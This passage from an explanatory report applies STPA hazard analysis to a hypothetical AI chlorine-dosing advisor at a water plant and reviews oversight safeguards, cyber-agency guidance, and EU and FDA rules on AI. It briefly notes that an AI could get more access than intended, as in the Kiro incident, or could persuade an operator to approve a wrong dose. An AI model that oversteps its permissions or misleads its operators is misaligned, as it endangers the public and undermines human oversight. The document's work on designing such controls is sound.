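A hypothetical water plant adds chlorine to river water to kill germs. An AI component recommends a dose based on the plant's sensors and the weather forecast. An operator approves or rejects the recommendation, and a controller runs the pump. A chlorine analyser at the plant's outlet sends readings back to the AI and the operator.

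The losses to prevent are people falling ill and the town losing its water supply. In this example, the hazards are water leaving the plant with less than 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which lets germs survive, or with more than 4 milligrams per litre, which could make people ill. The table covers one recommendation, to raise the chlorine dose.

| How it can be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
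|---|---|---|
| Not given | A storm washes sewage into the river and the AI recommends no change | The AI must recommend a higher dose whenever the incoming water needs one |
| Given wrongly | Dirt makes the analyser read low, so the AI recommends more chlorine when there is already plenty | The AI must not recommend a higher dose when a second analyser reads above 3 milligrams |
| Too early or too late | The recommendation arrives after the dirty water has passed the pump | The operator must get it 15 minutes before the dirty water arrives, and the higher dose must start when the water does |
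| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI ends the higher dose when the rain stops, but dirty water keeps coming for hours | The higher dose must continue until the incoming water has been clean for an hour, and then end |

The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. The AI might miss the storm because its training data came from dry years, or it might recommend the right dose while the operator is busy with another alarm. Retraining could fix the first problem but not the second.

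STPA also looks for unsafe combinations. Suppose the pump adds 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour to 1,000 cubic metres of water, which gives 2 milligrams per litre. At night, energy-saving software cuts the flow to 400 cubic metres an hour. The same 2,000 grams now gives 5 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit, even though the AI, the pump and the energy software all worked as intended.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods did and many more, in much less time and for much less money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found the cause. These results are encouraging, but Leveson invented STPA, and she and Thomas refer readers to workshop presentations for details. A longer list of scenarios also doesn't necessarily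 mean fewer accidents. Someone has to act on the list, and analysts can leave a link out of their diagram, such as energy software that another department bought.

### Six safeguards and what they cost

A company that runs six such water plants might enforce its constraints like this:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | At the water plants | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with a stopping rule | A fault that appears only in live use | Use the AI at one plant before the other five | The other plants wait for the benefits |
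| Narrow permissions | An AI that acts on a mistake before anyone sees it | The AI can read sensor data but can't reach the pump | Operators enter every dose by hand |
| Independent limits | A dangerous dose that the AI and the operator both miss | A second analyser shuts the outlet | Equipment, upkeep and false stops |
| Monitoring for drift | A gradual loss of accuracy | Compare each week's river water with the training data | Staff time spent on alarms |
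| Practised return to manual work | An AI outage, or staff who have forgotten how to work without it | Run one shift a month without the AI | More staff, and perhaps less exact dosing |
| Incident reporting | The same failure happening again elsewhere | Tell the other plants and the supplier about near misses | Time, and staff who fear blame |

### Staged release

CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) advise operators of industrial equipment to try an AI component on test equipment first, then on more realistic systems with real hardware attached. They should test it in production only after that, and can run a silent trial there before live use.

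A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the release. Suppose operators at the first plant used to get 1 percent of doses wrong, and the company will stop if 5 or more of the AI's first 200 recommendations are wrong. If the AI is exactly as good as the operators were, the rule will still stop it by chance about 5 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong three times as often as they were, the rule will stop it 72 percent of the time, but if it is wrong only twice as often, the rule will stop it 37 percent of the time. A stricter rule would stop more bad tools but also more good ones, so the company needs more cases to reduce both kinds of error.

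People can also waive a stopping rule, as NASA did with its launch limit before the Challenger disaster. The company should therefore give the decision to someone who doesn't depend on the release going ahead.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies such rules whenever engineers retrain a medical model. The software can approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians for review or reject it. It can also raise an alarm about the version already in use. The first version of the researchers' sepsis model caught 72.3 percent of cases. When a later version caught 70.2 percent, the software sent it for review because the drop exceeded the 1.5 points the researchers allowed. When the researchers trained a version on deliberately corrupted data, it caught only 43 percent, and the software rejected it and raised the alarm. Oddly,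 the software approved another version that caught 69.7 percent, a lower share than the version it had sent for review.

The researchers created these failures to check that the software responded as intended, so the test doesn't show that patients would be safer. Toronto's silent trial is better evidence for releasing in stages, because it stopped a useless kidney model before any doctor relied on it.

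### Narrow permissions and independent limits

An AI component with no connection to a pump cannot change its dose by itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending plant data out to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the control network. They also recommend logging the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

The case for narrow permissions rests on this logic and on incidents like Kiro's, where a role gave more access than Amazon intended. No study cited here measures how many failures narrow permissions prevent. Permissions can also widen over time, such as when an engineer grants extra access for one urgent job and nobody removes it. Even an AI that can only read data can convince an operator to enter the wrong dose.

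An independent limit protects against that. If the pump can deliver at most 3,500 grams of chlorine an hour, it can't take the water above 3.5 milligrams per litre at the normal flow, whatever the AI recommends and the operator approves. But at the night-time flow, the water could reach 8.75 milligrams per litre. A second analyser that shuts the outlet at 4 milligrams per litre would work at either flow. It has to stop the water as well as the chlorine, because if only the chlorine stops, the plant will send out untreated water. The plant also needs a lower limit, because too little chlorine is dangerous.

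The limit must not depend on the same information as the AI. Suppose the operator approves a dangerous dose once every two years, and the automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. An overdose then reaches the town once every 200 years. But if the AI and the shut-off use the same analyser, and it sticks at a low reading once every ten years, an overdose could reach the town that often.

The Uber crash in Tempe and the 737 MAX crashes are good evidence that a missing limit can contribute to deaths, but they don't show how often a working limit prevents deaths.

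### Monitoring for drift

Afdideh and colleagues also measured how well software can detect a change in the patients a model receives. They compared batches of patients from two hospitals with a reference group from the first hospital, using 34 features of the patients' records. The more a batch differed from the reference group, the higher its drift score.

With 25 patients in a batch, the score separated the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.82, and with 100 or more it separated them perfectly. The alarm caught every batch from the second hospital only when batches had at least 500 patients, which would take ten days to collect at 50 patients a day. None of the 100 batches of each size from the first hospital set off the alarm, but by the 3/n rule the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

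A switch from one hospital to another is a sudden change, and a gradual change may be harder to detect. The software also checks only the inputs. If the same readings start to mean something different, as with the generator bearings that began to fail at a lower temperature, the drift score may not change. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes to detect this, and that comparison can mislead if people have acted on the predictions.

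### Practised return to manual work

Staff who have to take over from an AI component need a procedure, recent practice and enough colleagues. The procedure is the easiest to provide, but the second 737 MAX crash showed that written information alone may not be enough.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian colonoscopy study tested whether it prevents people from losing skills when they work with AI. The two studies gave mixed evidence on whether this loss occurs.

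Even skilled staff may be too few to take over when an AI fails. Before it adopted AI, the water company might have had an operator at each of its six plants. Now two operators may supervise all six from one control room. Even if they practise dosing one plant by hand every month, they may be unable to dose all six at once, which they would have to do if the shared AI failed. A realistic drill would turn off the AI at all six plants, at a quiet time and with extra staff ready to help.

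### Incident reporting

Reporting a near miss at one plant can warn others, but only if the reporting system covers that kind of problem. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports to the FDA about 823 AI devices, made between 2010 and 2023. The review found the reporting system "insufficient" for judging whether the devices were safe and effective. One reason is that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so a hospital could follow every reporting rule without telling the FDA that its model was getting worse.

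A report can also miss the cause of a failure if the form asks only which part failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The pedals were the part that failed, but the cause was in the software, which did not show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked too hard and for too long. A better form would also ask what the person saw and expected.

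Suppliers hear from many customers, so they may notice a pattern first. CISA and ASD's ACSC say suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that an AI component can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners has four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Learn its particular risks, train staff, and agree who is responsible for what.
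- **Consider whether and how to use it.** Compare it with established tools, protect the plant's data, and ask suppliers what AI their products contain.
- **Set up governance and assurance.** Get senior leaders involved, test the AI, and keep checking that it meets safety rules.
- **Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.** Monitor the AI, and plan for what happens when it goes wrong.

The guidance says people remain responsible for safety. It advises plants not to let AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. If an AI only gives recommendations, a plant can review them through its existing process for approving changes. If the AI changes the control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds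 or other sensors to set points where a person must step in.

A plant should be able to fail safely by returning to ordinary automation or manual control without disrupting critical work. The agencies want staff to update their existing safety and emergency procedures to cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it. They also advise buyers to negotiate control over when AI features are on or off.

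NSA (2025), one of the partners, summarised the advice as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The advice is voluntary and reflects the experience of nine government agencies and several companies, but it includes no data on whether plants that follow it have fewer accidents.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this advice a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers will have to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias. However, the article doesn't set a minimum share of AI errors that they must catch, and even doctors trained to use AI can be misled by its errors.

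This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it along with the other requirements for high-risk AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses, which include critical infrastructure according to National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

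A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of an AI system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This avoids disrupting existing services, but it gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then put off improvements.

It isn't entirely clear whether the water plant's AI would count as high-risk, which in water supply depends on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amendment's preamble, AI meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function, so a supplier might argue that its product is meant only to save chlorine. But the new definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, and a wrong chlorine dose could do that.

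In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to update an AI medical device can agree on the changes with the FDA in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says such a plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease. Before release, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

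*2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found these plans in only 30 of the 295 AI devices the FDA cleared that year. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for a new kind of AI. The EU is considering adding similar plans to its medical device law.

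The FDA has yet to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, but aims to do so within the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor (2026)). It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, after asking in an August 2026 discussion paper, among other things, how to monitor generative AI devices once they are in use (FDA (2026)).

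### Can safeguards cause accidents?

Perrow's objection that safety devices make a system more complex applies to all of these safeguards. The cyber agencies partly agree, since they say adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for it to fail.

Leveson and Thomas give examples of safeguards that backfired. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after landing, until it detects that the plane is on the ground. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev landed so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. In 2013, a battery malfunction on a Boeing 787 also cut power to the system meant to clear the smoke. On Washington state ferries, an anti-theft device disabled rental cars when the ferry's motion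 moved them with their engines off, and the cars blocked the service until tow trucks came.

Analysts can respond by examining the safeguard in the same way as the AI. The shut-off at the water plant can also act wrongly, too late or for too long. If it closes the outlet during a large fire, the fire brigade may run out of water, so the plant needs a reserve tank or a way for an operator to reopen the outlet. STPA is suited to finding such problems, though analysts may still miss some.

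Some safeguards make a system simpler. Using a smaller pump, leaving out a network connection, and choosing an established tool instead of AI all remove ways for things to go wrong.

Neither reply justifies adding safeguards without limit. Suppose an overdose costs the water company $5 million. The operator approves a dangerous dose once every two years, so a shut-off that works 99 times in 100 saves nearly $2.5 million a year on average. It is still clearly worth having if it closes the outlet by mistake twice a year, at $20,000 each time. The company would then face one overdose every 200 years, at an average cost of $25,000 a year. A second shut-off could save at most that much but would add another $40,000 a year in false stops. The company would probably do better to spend the money on testing the first one.
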